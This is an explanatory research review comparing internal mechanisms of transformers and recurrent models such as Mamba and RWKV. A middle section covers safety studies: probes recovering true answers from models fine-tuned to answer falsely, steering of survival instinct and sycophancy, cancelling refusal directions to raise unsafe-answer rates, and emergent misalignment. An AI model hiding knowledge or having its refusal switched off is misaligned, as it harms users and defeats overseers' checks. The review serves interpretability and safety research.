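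It would also need a reliable way to identify complex features. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples. When human experts rated 64 of the features, GPT-4o's ratings accounted for only 29% of the variation in the experts' ratings.

The method also has trouble finding real differences. A low correlation might mean that Mamba lacks a feature, or that both models have a complex feature and respond to it differently. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, though such features may still exist. They also point out that sparse autoencoders recover only some of a model's features, and the missed features may be less similar across the two models.

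### How each model repeats a pattern

Two models that share a feature may use it differently, so researchers compare their circuits, the sets of components that work together to produce a behaviour. One of the best studied is the induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the circuit predicts "Curie". This is a simple kind of in-context learning, since the model picks up the pattern from the prompt without changing its weights.

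When "Marie Curie" has appeared earlier in a text, a transformer predicts "Curie" after the second "Marie" mainly through two attention heads (a head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). At "Curie", the first head attends to the previous token and records that it was "Marie". At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Curie" and copies it into the prediction.

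Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how it does this. They ran Mamba on a normal text and on an altered one, for example with "Curie" replaced by another name. They then inserted one internal value from the altered run into the normal run and measured how much the score for the right answer fell. A large fall means the replaced value carried information the model needed.

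Each condition used 128 random examples, with 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences. Replacing the state in layer 17, just before the second "Marie", lowered the score by 8 to 10 units. A fall of 9 units divides the odds of the right answer by about 8,000. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had little.

Next they looked for where the information enters layer 17's state. Replacing the state's input at "Marie" or "Curie" had no effect, but replacing it at "won" lowered the score by 9 to 17 units. The convolution carries the information to "won", where it covers both "Marie" and "Curie". Altering either one before the convolution also lowered the score substantially.

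So Mamba stores the pair one token later than might be expected, which Wang and colleagues call the off-by-one motif. At "Curie" the convolution already covers "Marie", so Mamba could store the pair there, and the researchers don't know why it doesn't. They found the same delay in a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. Information about each name enters the state at the token after the name.

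### Is it the same mechanism?

Wang and colleagues say that the two models implement the same induction algorithm, though they describe their comparison as qualitative. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, provide a more detailed test. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall, an artificial task with sequences like

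A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

where the right continuation is 3, because 3 followed the earlier C. The letters are keys and the numbers are values.

Arora and colleagues corrupted the earlier key, which made the question unanswerable, then restored the original activations at one position just before the model's second layer. In transformers with at least 32 dimensions, restoring the activations at the value's position, here the 3, brought the probability of the right answer back to about 100%, because the transformer had stored the link between C and 3 there.

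The largest Mamba model originally assigned the right answer a 90% probability. Restoring the value's position left that probability at about 5%, while restoring the final C returned it to 90%. Mamba's first layer had already found the answer by then, so the model seemed to use an entirely different mechanism.

Inspecting the layers, however, showed that in 9 of the 10 Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key, in this example from C to F. F comes immediately after the value, so this is the same off-by-one delay. The models were not trained on the Pile or any natural language, so the delay doesn't depend on either.

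Without its convolution, Mamba couldn't learn associative recall at all. But Arora and colleagues built a second task, in which the distance between linked symbols can vary, and Mamba learned that one without the convolution. It stored the link at the value's position and retrieved it in the next layer, much as a transformer does.

Both tasks seem to require a model to link two items and find the link again, but they do not determine where the model stores the link or which components create and retrieve it. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the level of detail at which the models are compared. It is much safer to predict that future models will have *some* induction mechanism than that they will have the two attention heads found in transformers.

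### Retrieval in larger models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied retrieval in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model has to answer with the letter of the right option, so it needs to know the answer and find its letter in the prompt.

The proposed mechanism has two stages. A gather head summarises each option at its last token, usually a line break. An aggregate head in a later layer then selects the relevant summary. For a state-space model, researchers can calculate how strongly each earlier token affects the current output and read the result much like an attention pattern.

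In a cut-down version of Llama-3.1-8B, one head of each type was enough for 66% on MMLU. Removing either one reduced the score to about 25%, the level of random guessing, but hardly changed scores on tests of factual knowledge. Bick and colleagues then restricted the heads in Llama and two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, to the connections that the proposed mechanism needs, and MMLU scores stayed the same.

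Llamba is a poor control because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads appear in the same two layers as Llama's, 16 and 17, which could easily be a result of that training. Falcon-Mamba is much better evidence of convergence. It has these heads in layers 35 and 36 of 64, also near the middle.

The state-space models carry out the mechanism less precisely. Their gather heads pick up information from outside the option, and their aggregate heads spread over neighbouring tokens. The cut-down Llama reaches 98% of the full model's MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86%. Llama and Falcon-Mamba differ in more than architecture, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

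Bick and colleagues dispute a view they attribute to Arora and colleagues, that transformers and state-space models retrieve information in different ways. They argue that small models trained on artificial tasks may not behave like large ones trained on language. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer mechanism they found in Mamba without convolutions may explain what Bick and colleagues saw. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it, because Arora and colleagues tested small models rather than Falcon-Mamba or Llamba.

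### Hybrids as a comparison within one model

Some models combine attention layers with Mamba layers. These hybrids are useful controls because all their layers are trained in the same run, on the same text, with the same tokenizer and optimizer settings. If the two kinds of layer behave differently, none of these shared factors can be the reason.

Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six Mamba layers for each attention layer. When Bick and colleagues disabled retrieval in nine of its attention heads, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, but its score on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, shows that Mamba layers can learn to aggregate, but in Zamba2 attention seems to do most of the aggregation. Bick and colleagues chose the nine heads because they mattered for MMLU and did not disable any Mamba layers for comparison, so the Mamba layers may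 still contribute.

Another experiment put attention back into Llamba, a state-space model. In the version tested, each layer had been trained separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama, and the model scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing layer 17 with Llama's original raised the score to 50%, and replacing a single head in that layer raised it to 44%. Most other replacements had little effect or lowered the score.

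*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) uses this finding to design hybrids. It identifies the important heads by removing each head in turn and measuring how much performance drops.

### One dominant direction

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compare the geometry of the residual stream. They use a larger matched pair, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, along with Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B. For each layer, they collected about 500,000 token vectors and measured how evenly the vectors spread across the available dimensions. They used three measures:

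- the share of all variation that lies along the single strongest direction
- RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the model effectively uses
- IsoScore, which is 1 when the vectors spread equally in every direction

In transformers, one direction accounts for a large share of the variation. State-space models spread the variation much more evenly, with higher IsoScores throughout and a higher RankMe in all but the last layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz note that Pythia spreads it more evenly than some other transformers do, but still far less evenly than Mamba does.

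In Jamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, the strongest direction becomes more dominant after every attention layer, then weakens over the following Mamba layers. RankMe falls after attention and then recovers. This is good evidence that attention causes the difference, because the training is otherwise the same for both kinds of layer.

The text also says that IsoScore rises after attention layers. That would mean the vectors become more evenly spread, which contradicts the paper's finding that transformers have lower IsoScores. The figure caption mentions only the strongest direction. "Increase" is probably a mistake for "decrease", and the other two measures support the conclusion on their own.

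### What the different geometry leaves unchanged

Despite this difference, compressing a token's vector affected predictions in a similar pattern across the layers of Pythia and Mamba. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed the vector for one token to a small number of dimensions, put the reconstruction back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed. The correlations between the two models' patterns were between 0.85 and 0.91. A stricter measure, which also requires the size of the changes to agree, was 0.64 at the tightest compression and 0.83 at the loosest. These figures exclude Mamba's last layer, which is much more sensitive to compression.

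They then looked at concepts, using Wikipedia sentences that state a fact, such as the continent a place is in or a person's occupation. Linear probes needed about the same number of dimensions to identify the fact in both models. Removing the strongest directions also reduced accuracy by similar amounts, so the transformer's dominant direction does not seem to hold most of this information.

However, each vector came from the last token of the answer. In a sentence about Europe, the probe reads the vector at "Europe" and has to identify Europe. It can succeed largely because the model keeps track of the current token, even if the model doesn't represent the fact at all. The probes have the same problem as the single-token features.

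Before whitening, which evens out how much each direction varies, CKA averaged 0.78 across layers for sentences about a single relation and 0.52 for general text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the models agree more locally than globally. But many sentences about continents share the same few answers, so the score would rise if both models just grouped together the sentences whose answer is "Europe".

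The number of inputs may also matter, since chance CKA is higher when there are few inputs relative to dimensions. If all 2,048 dimensions in each model varied equally, the formula in the previous section would give a chance score of 0.17 for the 10,000 tokens of general text and 0.67 for a relation with 1,000 sentences. Real baselines should be lower because the variation is less even. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz checked that their scores are stable across random samples, but a stable score can still be too high. Shuffling the inputs would measure the chance scores and show how much of the gap remains after accounting for them.

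Neighbour overlap is less vulnerable to this problem. The ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens overlapped heavily between layers at similar depths, both in the Falcon pair and in Pythia and Mamba, compared with a chance level of 0.001. Token identity can still contribute to this overlap, although less for common words. Suppose both models group identical tokens together but arrange each group arbitrarily. Each occurrence of a word that appears 11 times would have the same ten neighbours in both models. If "the" appeared 500 times, the average overlap for each occurrence would be only about 0.02.

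### Agreement after 4% of training

Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout its training, which let Ben-Artzy and Schwartz check when its agreement with Mamba appears. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through, CKA and neighbour overlap with the finished Mamba were already high. Pythia was then about as similar to the finished Mamba as it was to its own final version. Pythia's IsoScore and the strength of its dominant direction took until about 25% of training to settle.

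This shows that the agreement does not depend on abilities that Pythia learned late in training. That is evidence against the idea that these models agree because both are highly capable, at least for the kind of agreement that CKA and neighbour overlap can detect.

Agreement between the models early in training doesn't show whether the task or the data is responsible. At that stage, models presumably learn common patterns, such as which words are frequent and which tend to occur together. These patterns come from the shared text, but models also need them to do the prediction task, so early agreement is consistent with both explanations. It would be more informative to compare models trained on different text at the same early stage of training.

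The scores are also fairly coarse, since they barely changed while Pythia continued to learn during the remaining 96% of its training. Two models could agree at step 5,000 and still learn quite different things afterwards. There is also no evidence of how early Mamba reaches this point, because no intermediate checkpoints from its training were available.

### What the pair isolates

The Pythia-Mamba comparison tests the effect of architecture, mainly how a model carries forward information from earlier tokens. Most of the features that sparse autoencoders find do not require attention, since they match almost as well in Mamba as in another Pythia model. Attention does seem to affect how evenly a model uses its dimensions and how precisely it retrieves information. A researcher who studied only transformers could easily have mistaken those properties for general facts about language models.

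Comparing Mamba with the transformer can't show whether any similarity between them comes from the task or from their shared text, tokenizer or training objective. Adding RWKV doesn't rule out the text as the cause, since it was also trained on the Pile.

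## Steering and hidden knowledge in recurrent models, trained afresh or converted

Many of the features that Pythia and Mamba share concern single words or punctuation marks. Safety researchers care more about whether they can change a model's behaviour by altering its internals, and recover its knowledge when it answers falsely. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried three methods developed on transformers on Mamba and RWKV.

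### Steering with a contrast vector

The first method changes behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues used two-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appears twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter. The steering vector for layer ℓ is

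v_ℓ = (average h_ℓ with the behaviour) − (average h_ℓ without it)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at the answer letter. They then added a multiple of v_ℓ, usually between −3 and 3, while the model answered, and measured how much the probability of the behaviour changed.

Paulo and colleagues' best-matched pair is Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer. Both were trained on the SlimPajama text collection, and the team fine-tuned both on the OpenHermes 2.5 chat dataset. The largest change from steering was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.20 in BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed.

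Another comparison paired RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering changed Llama's behavior more, but a larger multiplier didn't always produce a larger effect. RWKV's response was smaller but steadier. This pair is a weaker test of architecture because the models also had different chat training, RWKV on the OpenHermes dataset and Llama at Meta.

All these figures come from the layer with the largest effect at each multiplier. Taking a maximum inflates the result, as it does with best-match correlations. Repeating the search with a random vector would show how much of a 0.15 change comes from the choice of layer.

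### Steering the state

Recurrent models can also be steered through their state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference of averages on the state, which in each Mamba block has one part for the convolution and one for the recurrence. Adding that vector also changed behaviour. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects. The researchers suggest that a change to the residual stream already reaches the state, so the two interventions partly overlap.

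The two methods differ more when the model writes at length. Residual-stream steering adds the vector at every token, whereas a single change to the state can be enough because the state carries information forward. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV for a story about dogs and altered its state once, at the last token before the response, with a vector contrasting "use French" with "write in English". The model wrote the story in French. They show a handful of such examples and report no success rate.

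### Reading predictions from middle layers

The second method, the logit lens, converts the residual stream h_ℓ from a middle layer directly into next-token probabilities, as though the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and offset, A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ, trained for each layer to bring the resulting probabilities close to the model's final prediction.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for RWKV-v4 3B, using held-out text from the Pile. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

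This result was likely because the method depends on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with transformers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether language prediction itself makes models refine a guess layer by layer. The plain LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained would be a harder test because it had no residual stream.

The one clear difference was that in Mamba's early layers, the lenses mostly returned the current token instead of predicting the next one. Recurrence probably doesn't explain this. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so an almost unchanged input vector decodes to the input token. RWKV-v4, which is also recurrent, has separate tables, and the logit lens worked much better in its early layers. Someone comparing only Mamba and Pythia might have attributed the difference to Mamba's lack of attention.

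### Recovering answers from models trained to be wrong

The third test bears most directly on safety. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B separately on each of eleven true-or-false tasks. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. A probe that still picks out the correct answer detects information that the model's output doesn't reveal.

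The scores below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Type of probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |

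The main results table probably understates BTLM's score for logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements. It gives 0.52, barely better than guessing, against Mamba's 0.76, which would be a striking gap between architectures. The longer version of the paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), lists BTLM's score for each task, and those scores average 0.71. The score for the last task is exactly 0.52, so someone probably copied the wrong column.

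Scores also varied widely between tasks. With logistic regression, both models scored above 0.95 on judging sentiment but close to chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. The longer version also gives scores for the models' own outputs on Bob's hard questions. If these are measured against the correct answers, as the probes' scores are, the outputs were mostly wrong only on authorship, addition and subtraction. On those three tasks, logistic regression averaged 0.69 for Mamba and 0.62 for BTLM, a weaker recovery of hidden knowledge than the headline figures suggest.

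Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had switched from Alice to Bob, by measuring how unusual the probes' outputs were across all layers. This worked slightly better on the transformer, with scores of 0.81 to 0.85, than on Mamba, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82.

So attention isn't necessary for a probe to recover a correct answer that the output contradicts. The small gaps between the models are harder to interpret, because there is only one base model of each kind, and without a second seed we can't tell how much two Mambas would differ. The two models also had the same pretraining text and the same fine-tuning to treat Alice and Bob differently.

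### Refusal directions beyond attention

In transformers, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. They compute it much like a steering vector, by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, looked for such a direction in Falcon-Mamba-7B, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2-7B.

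They ran a transformer, Llama-3.1-8B, and a recurrent model, Falcon-Mamba, on the same prompts and found the rotation that best aligned their activations. After the rotation, a harm detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B worked almost perfectly on Falcon-Mamba. On the hardest category of prompts, which they had left out of the fitting, it scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own detector.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether the direction from Llama still controls refusal in Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 by cancelling it in each model. In Falcon-Mamba, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 10.5% to 44%. When they cancelled a random direction instead, the share was 9%. In RWKV-6, the share rose from 3% to 55%, but cancelling a random direction also raised it to 32%, so general disruption may explain much of the effect.

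The rotation is weaker evidence than it appears. Bosco and Srinivasan are right that a rotation can't invent a direction the second model lacks. But they fitted it on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between those two groups was probably one of the main things it lined up. Any two models that separate the groups could pass, even if they agreed on little else. As a check, they fitted a rotation on mismatched prompts, and the detector's score fell to 0.33. That addresses the problem only if harmful prompts were still paired with other harmful prompts.

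In Zamba2, cancelling the direction had a very large effect in the Mamba layers but only a small effect, which could be noise, in the attention layers. Bick and colleagues found that retrieval in the same model depends heavily on attention, so the two abilities may rely on different kinds of layer. But Zamba2 has far more Mamba layers than attention layers, and even a random direction did more damage in the Mamba layers.

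Similar training could explain the shared direction, and this is a bigger problem here than it was for Pythia and Mamba. Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning them on example requests and suitable replies, and different companies may use similar examples or replies written by another company's model. Bosco and Srinivasan do not list shared training text among their study's limitations. However, they found that a probe could also detect harmful requests in five base Mamba models, which had not yet been trained as assistants. The ability to recognise harm therefore seems to come from ordinary text prediction, whatever the source of the refusal.

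### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Some researchers attribute this to persona features, which are directions that correspond to a type of character the model plays. There appears to be no dedicated test of emergent misalignment in Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid. Bosco and Srinivasan worked with a persona direction in such models, but the persona came from attack prompts that ask the model to play a character, not from fine-tuning. In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing that direction while strengthening refusal cut the attacks' success rate from 81.5% to 17.5%. The same combination did not work in RWKV-6 or Zamba2.

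*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing emergent misalignment in a recurrent model, though only incidentally. One of the six models it fine-tuned was Qwen3.5-27B, which probably combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, though this should be checked before relying on it. The fine-tuned models behaved less badly on prompts that were further from the fine-tuning data, as measured in the original model's activations. In a comparison of four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.86 for Qwen3.5-27B and between −0.64 and −0.84 for the others. If Qwen3.5-27B is a hybrid, the pattern holds in at least one hybrid, but a model with attention layers can't show that attention is unnecessary.

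Li and colleagues found that a model's misalignment direction can depend on which harmful dataset it was fine-tuned on, whereas earlier work had reported nearly the same direction across datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. If the direction varies this much within one model, researchers would have to fine-tune Mamba and a transformer on the same examples before attributing a difference between them to architecture.

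### How to turn a transformer into a recurrent model

Training a large recurrent model from nothing is expensive, so developers often convert an existing transformer instead. In attention, each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v, and the layer combines earlier values according to how well their keys fit the current query. Without the softmax, the function that turns those fits into weights adding up to 1, the output at token t is

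y_t = Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s, summed over tokens s up to t

A recurrent layer can produce the same output from a running table S, with S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ and y_t = S_t q_t. The table never grows, and the matrices that produced q, k and v in the transformer are still used. But removing the softmax damages the model, so it needs more training.

*RADLADS*, a method that Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, used to convert Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to a variant of RWKV, works like this:

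1. Copy the transformer, but replace every attention layer with a recurrent one. Put the old query, key, value and output matrices into the matching places in the new layer. Give parameters with no counterpart, such as the rate at which the state decays, their usual starting values.
2. Train each new layer to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, on about 100 million tokens.
3. Remove the attention layers and train the whole model to match the transformer's next-token probabilities, usually on about 500 million tokens. The training minimises Σ p log(p/q), where p is the transformer's probability for each possible token and q is the new model's.
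4. Train on longer texts for another 100 million tokens, with ordinary next-token prediction.

Conversion takes 350 to 700 million tokens in total, less than 0.005% of the number used to train the original model. The best 7B converted model scored 68.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 71.7% for the transformer.

Other methods vary widely in how much text they need. Goldstein and colleagues report that one version of LoLCATs used only 40 million tokens but produced a model that scored below random guessing on MMLU. They report 3 to 5 billion tokens for MOHAWK, an earlier three-stage method. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues used 20 billion tokens to convert Llama 3 and another chat model into hybrids that keep some attention layers. They froze the layers that process each token separately, assuming that these hold most of the knowledge, and trained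 the new Mamba layers partly on text the original model had generated.

Converted models are poor controls because, if one shares a feature with its source transformer, the simplest explanation is that it inherited the feature. Goldstein and colleagues tried starting the query, key, value and output matrices from random values. Performance was worse but still reasonable, presumably because the converted model kept the transformer's other weights.

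### Measuring descent

Converted models could still help to answer a different question, which is how much similarity a model inherits from the one it was converted from. The comparison needs a transformer, a recurrent model converted from it, and a recurrent model trained afresh on the same text with the same tokenizer. If the converted model is more similar to the transformer than the fresh model is, the difference would be an estimate of the inherited similarity.

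The scores for Pythia and Mamba suggest the range in which a converted model might fall. Pythia's features matched those of a Mamba trained from scratch at 0.68 on average, and matched a second set of features from the same Pythia at 0.81. If a converted Pythia scored 0.80 against the original, it would have kept nearly all the extra similarity that comes from starting as the same model, and treating it as an independent model would greatly overstate convergence. A score near 0.68 would mean that conversion had erased most of that extra similarity.

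Most of the materials for comparing converted and freshly trained models already exist. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted Pythia-1B into a Mamba-like model that predicts text almost as well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 14.01 against Pythia's 13.86. They note that the original Mamba used Pythia's tokenizer and trained for a similar number of steps. But their converted model keeps Pythia's separate per-token layers, which standard Mamba lacks, so a clean comparison would train the converted design from scratch on the Pile. Training a third copy from random weights on Pythia's predictions alone would help separate what passes through the weights from what passes through the outputs.

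Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the internals of all three models. The closest is Bick and colleagues' finding that the converted model Llamba has its retrieval heads in the same two layers as Llama. Studies of transformers derived from other transformers are more common. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model made by copying every other layer of GPT-2 and then training the copy partly on GPT-2's predictions. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) traces how a teacher and its student continue a sequence of numbers, and finds that the student kept some of the teacher's attention-head functions and dropped others.

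### Facts to check before using a recurrent model as a control

The origin of a model's weights matters most, and it can't be inferred from the architecture. QRWKV6-72B contains no attention, but most of its weights were initialized from Qwen2.5-72B. Some conversions also draw on two source models, as with Llamba-8B, which learned from both the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1.

The text used to convert a model can be a small part of its total training text. Goldstein and colleagues converted Qwen using a public web collection called DCLM, but Qwen's own training text, which was more than 20,000 times larger, had already shaped the weights. Models trained afresh can also be ambiguous. "Mamba-2.8B" can mean a version trained on the Pile or one trained on SlimPajama, so a researcher has to use the version whose training text matches the transformer's.

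A converted model normally keeps its source model's tokenizer and token vectors. For a model trained from scratch, using the transformer's tokenizer helps when testing the effect of attention, because it rules out tokenization as a cause of any difference, but it is a drawback when testing whether a feature depends on how text is split into tokens.

Training text written by other models is the hardest to trace. Paulo and colleagues name OpenHermes 2.5 as the chat data for their recurrent models, but don't say who or what wrote its conversations. If another chat model wrote them, then Mamba, RWKV and BTLM all learned part of their behaviour from that model. This is less of a concern for base models trained on older text. The Pile, which was used to train Pythia and the original Mamba, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it contains far less model-written text than a recent copy of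 the web.

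## Number representations across transformers, recurrent networks and word vectors

Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text, so a feature they share could come from that text as easily as from the task. Researchers studying numbers have done more to separate these two sources, by comparing number vectors across many architectures and by training models on text with scrambled numbers.

### The claim that language models represent numbers alike

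The eight transformers that Štefánik and colleagues compared share the same 63 strongest waves. The researchers also checked whether two models place the same pairs of numbers close together. In every pair of models, number vectors agreed better than vectors for random word pieces did, although the Phi models matched the others less well.

A probe could also recover a number's exact value from a model's activations. It projects the activations onto a set of sine waves with learned frequencies, heights and starting points, then picks the number from 0 to 999 that fits the waves best. The probe was trained on some numbers and tested on others, using text from recipes, medical codes and arithmetic problems. It was right more than 90% of the time in most layers of the six models tested.

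The models seem to use these waves. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, Štefánik and colleagues pushed its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. At the layer and strength that worked best, this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Because the correction itself contains the right answer, the result shows that later layers can use the wave format, but it doesn't show that blurred waves caused the mistakes.

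*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) had already found an exception in OLMo 2 32B. The model's number vectors show little of the wave pattern, yet it got 0.05% of additions wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B. Štefánik and colleagues' size limit excluded this model. OLMo 2 32B may still build waves in later layers, but it can add well without regular ones in its token vectors.

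All eight models probably have related tokenizers. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, compared ten vocabularies and report that Llama 3 and OLMo 2 both build on the one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Phi-4 probably does too. Kadlčík and colleagues chose these three families because each gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token, so the claim of universality covers only models that divide numbers this way.

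### Two measures of periodic structure

Fu and colleagues measure periodic structure in two ways. Both start from the vectors e(0) to e(999) that a model has for single-token numbers.

The Fourier spectrum gives the strength of each possible wave in these vectors. A wave that repeats every T numbers has frequency ν = 1/T, and

F_ν = (1/√1000) Σ e(n) e^(−2πiνn), summed over n from 0 to 999

The squared length of F_ν is the wave's power. For example, at period 2 the exponential is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the formula adds the even numbers' vectors and subtracts the odd numbers' vectors. The power is large when the two groups have different averages. A peak is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

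The mod-T probe is a linear classifier that takes e(n) and predicts the remainder when n is divided by T. For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. Fu and colleagues train the probe on nine tenths of the numbers, test it on the rest, and rescale its accuracy:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The κ scores are percentages, so a score of 85.4 at T = 10 means the probe correctly predicts the last digit of about 87% of the numbers it wasn't trained on.

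Fu and colleagues call it spectral convergence when models share the peaks, and geometric convergence when a linear probe can also recover the remainders.

### Peaks in every system, including a table of counts

Every pretrained model that Fu and colleagues examined has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The transformers include GPT-2, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear, which the paper classes as non-transformers, have the same peaks. So do the older static word vectors GloVe and FastText.

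Fu and colleagues found these same periods in raw counts of the training text, so finding them in models is not strong evidence that predicting text requires a model to track last digits.

Suppose every number from 0 to 999 occurs equally often, except that multiples of 10 occur somewhat more often. The spectrum of these counts has equal peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, and is zero everywhere else apart from the constant term. A preference for round numbers is therefore enough to produce the periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 that *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found in GPT-2-XL.

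Number frequencies probably enter the vectors through next-token prediction. In the models that Fu and colleagues trained themselves, a token's vector also helps determine its score as a possible next token. The model has to give common numbers higher scores on average, so their vectors should partly reflect their frequency.

### A peak without readable digits

Fu and colleagues prove that a model can have strong periodic power even when a linear probe can't read the remainders. Their construction uses vectors with only one dimension, so each number is a point on a line:

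e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

The number 47, for example, lies at 35 + 4B.

With B = 0.03, numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 37.97, and those ending in 8 lie between 40 and 42.97. Each last digit has its own cluster, and a linear classifier can separate the clusters perfectly.

With B = 31, the number 47 lies at 159 on the line, between 50 at 155 and 53 at 170. Numbers ending in 7 range from 35 to 3,104, mixed with numbers ending in all the other digits. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, and no choice of intervals classifies more than 10.9% of the numbers correctly.

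The power at period 10 is the same in both cases because it depends only on the average position of each group. B changes only the spread within each group, so numbers ending in 7 are on average 5 units above those ending in 6 whatever its value.

| | B = 0.03 | B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between the ten group averages | 206.25 | 206.25 |
| Variance within each group | 0.75 | about 801,000 |
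| Between divided by within | 275 | 0.00026 |
| Best accuracy of a linear classifier | 100% | at most 10.9% |

In general, the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on), divided by the number of vectors, equals the variance between the group averages. High power doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work, because however large the power is, some arrangement of the vectors keeps every linear classifier close to chance.

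Fu and colleagues go slightly too far when they also say that no linear probe can beat chance without power. Suppose three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, so there is no power at period 2, but guessing "even" below zero and "odd" above it gets four of the six right. Perfect linear separation does require power, because groups that a linear classifier separates completely can't have the same average.

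The LSTM from the first section is a real example of a peak without readable digits. It has more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variance is about a hundred times smaller, even in the direction that best separates the last digits. Fu and colleagues trace this to very uneven variation within the groups. The LSTM's within-group variance is 8,569 times as large in its highest-variance direction as in its lowest, and residual connections reduce that figure to 1,048. According to their bounds, two models with the LSTM's power and unevenness could differ in separability by a factor of up to about 77,000, so separability can't be determined from the spectrum alone.

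### The optimizer can change the ranking

For the controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. All models used the Llama 3 tokenizer. The researchers trained three of the architectures with two optimizers, the widely used AdamW and the newer Muon. The table gives the probe scores for last digits.

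| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | near 0 |

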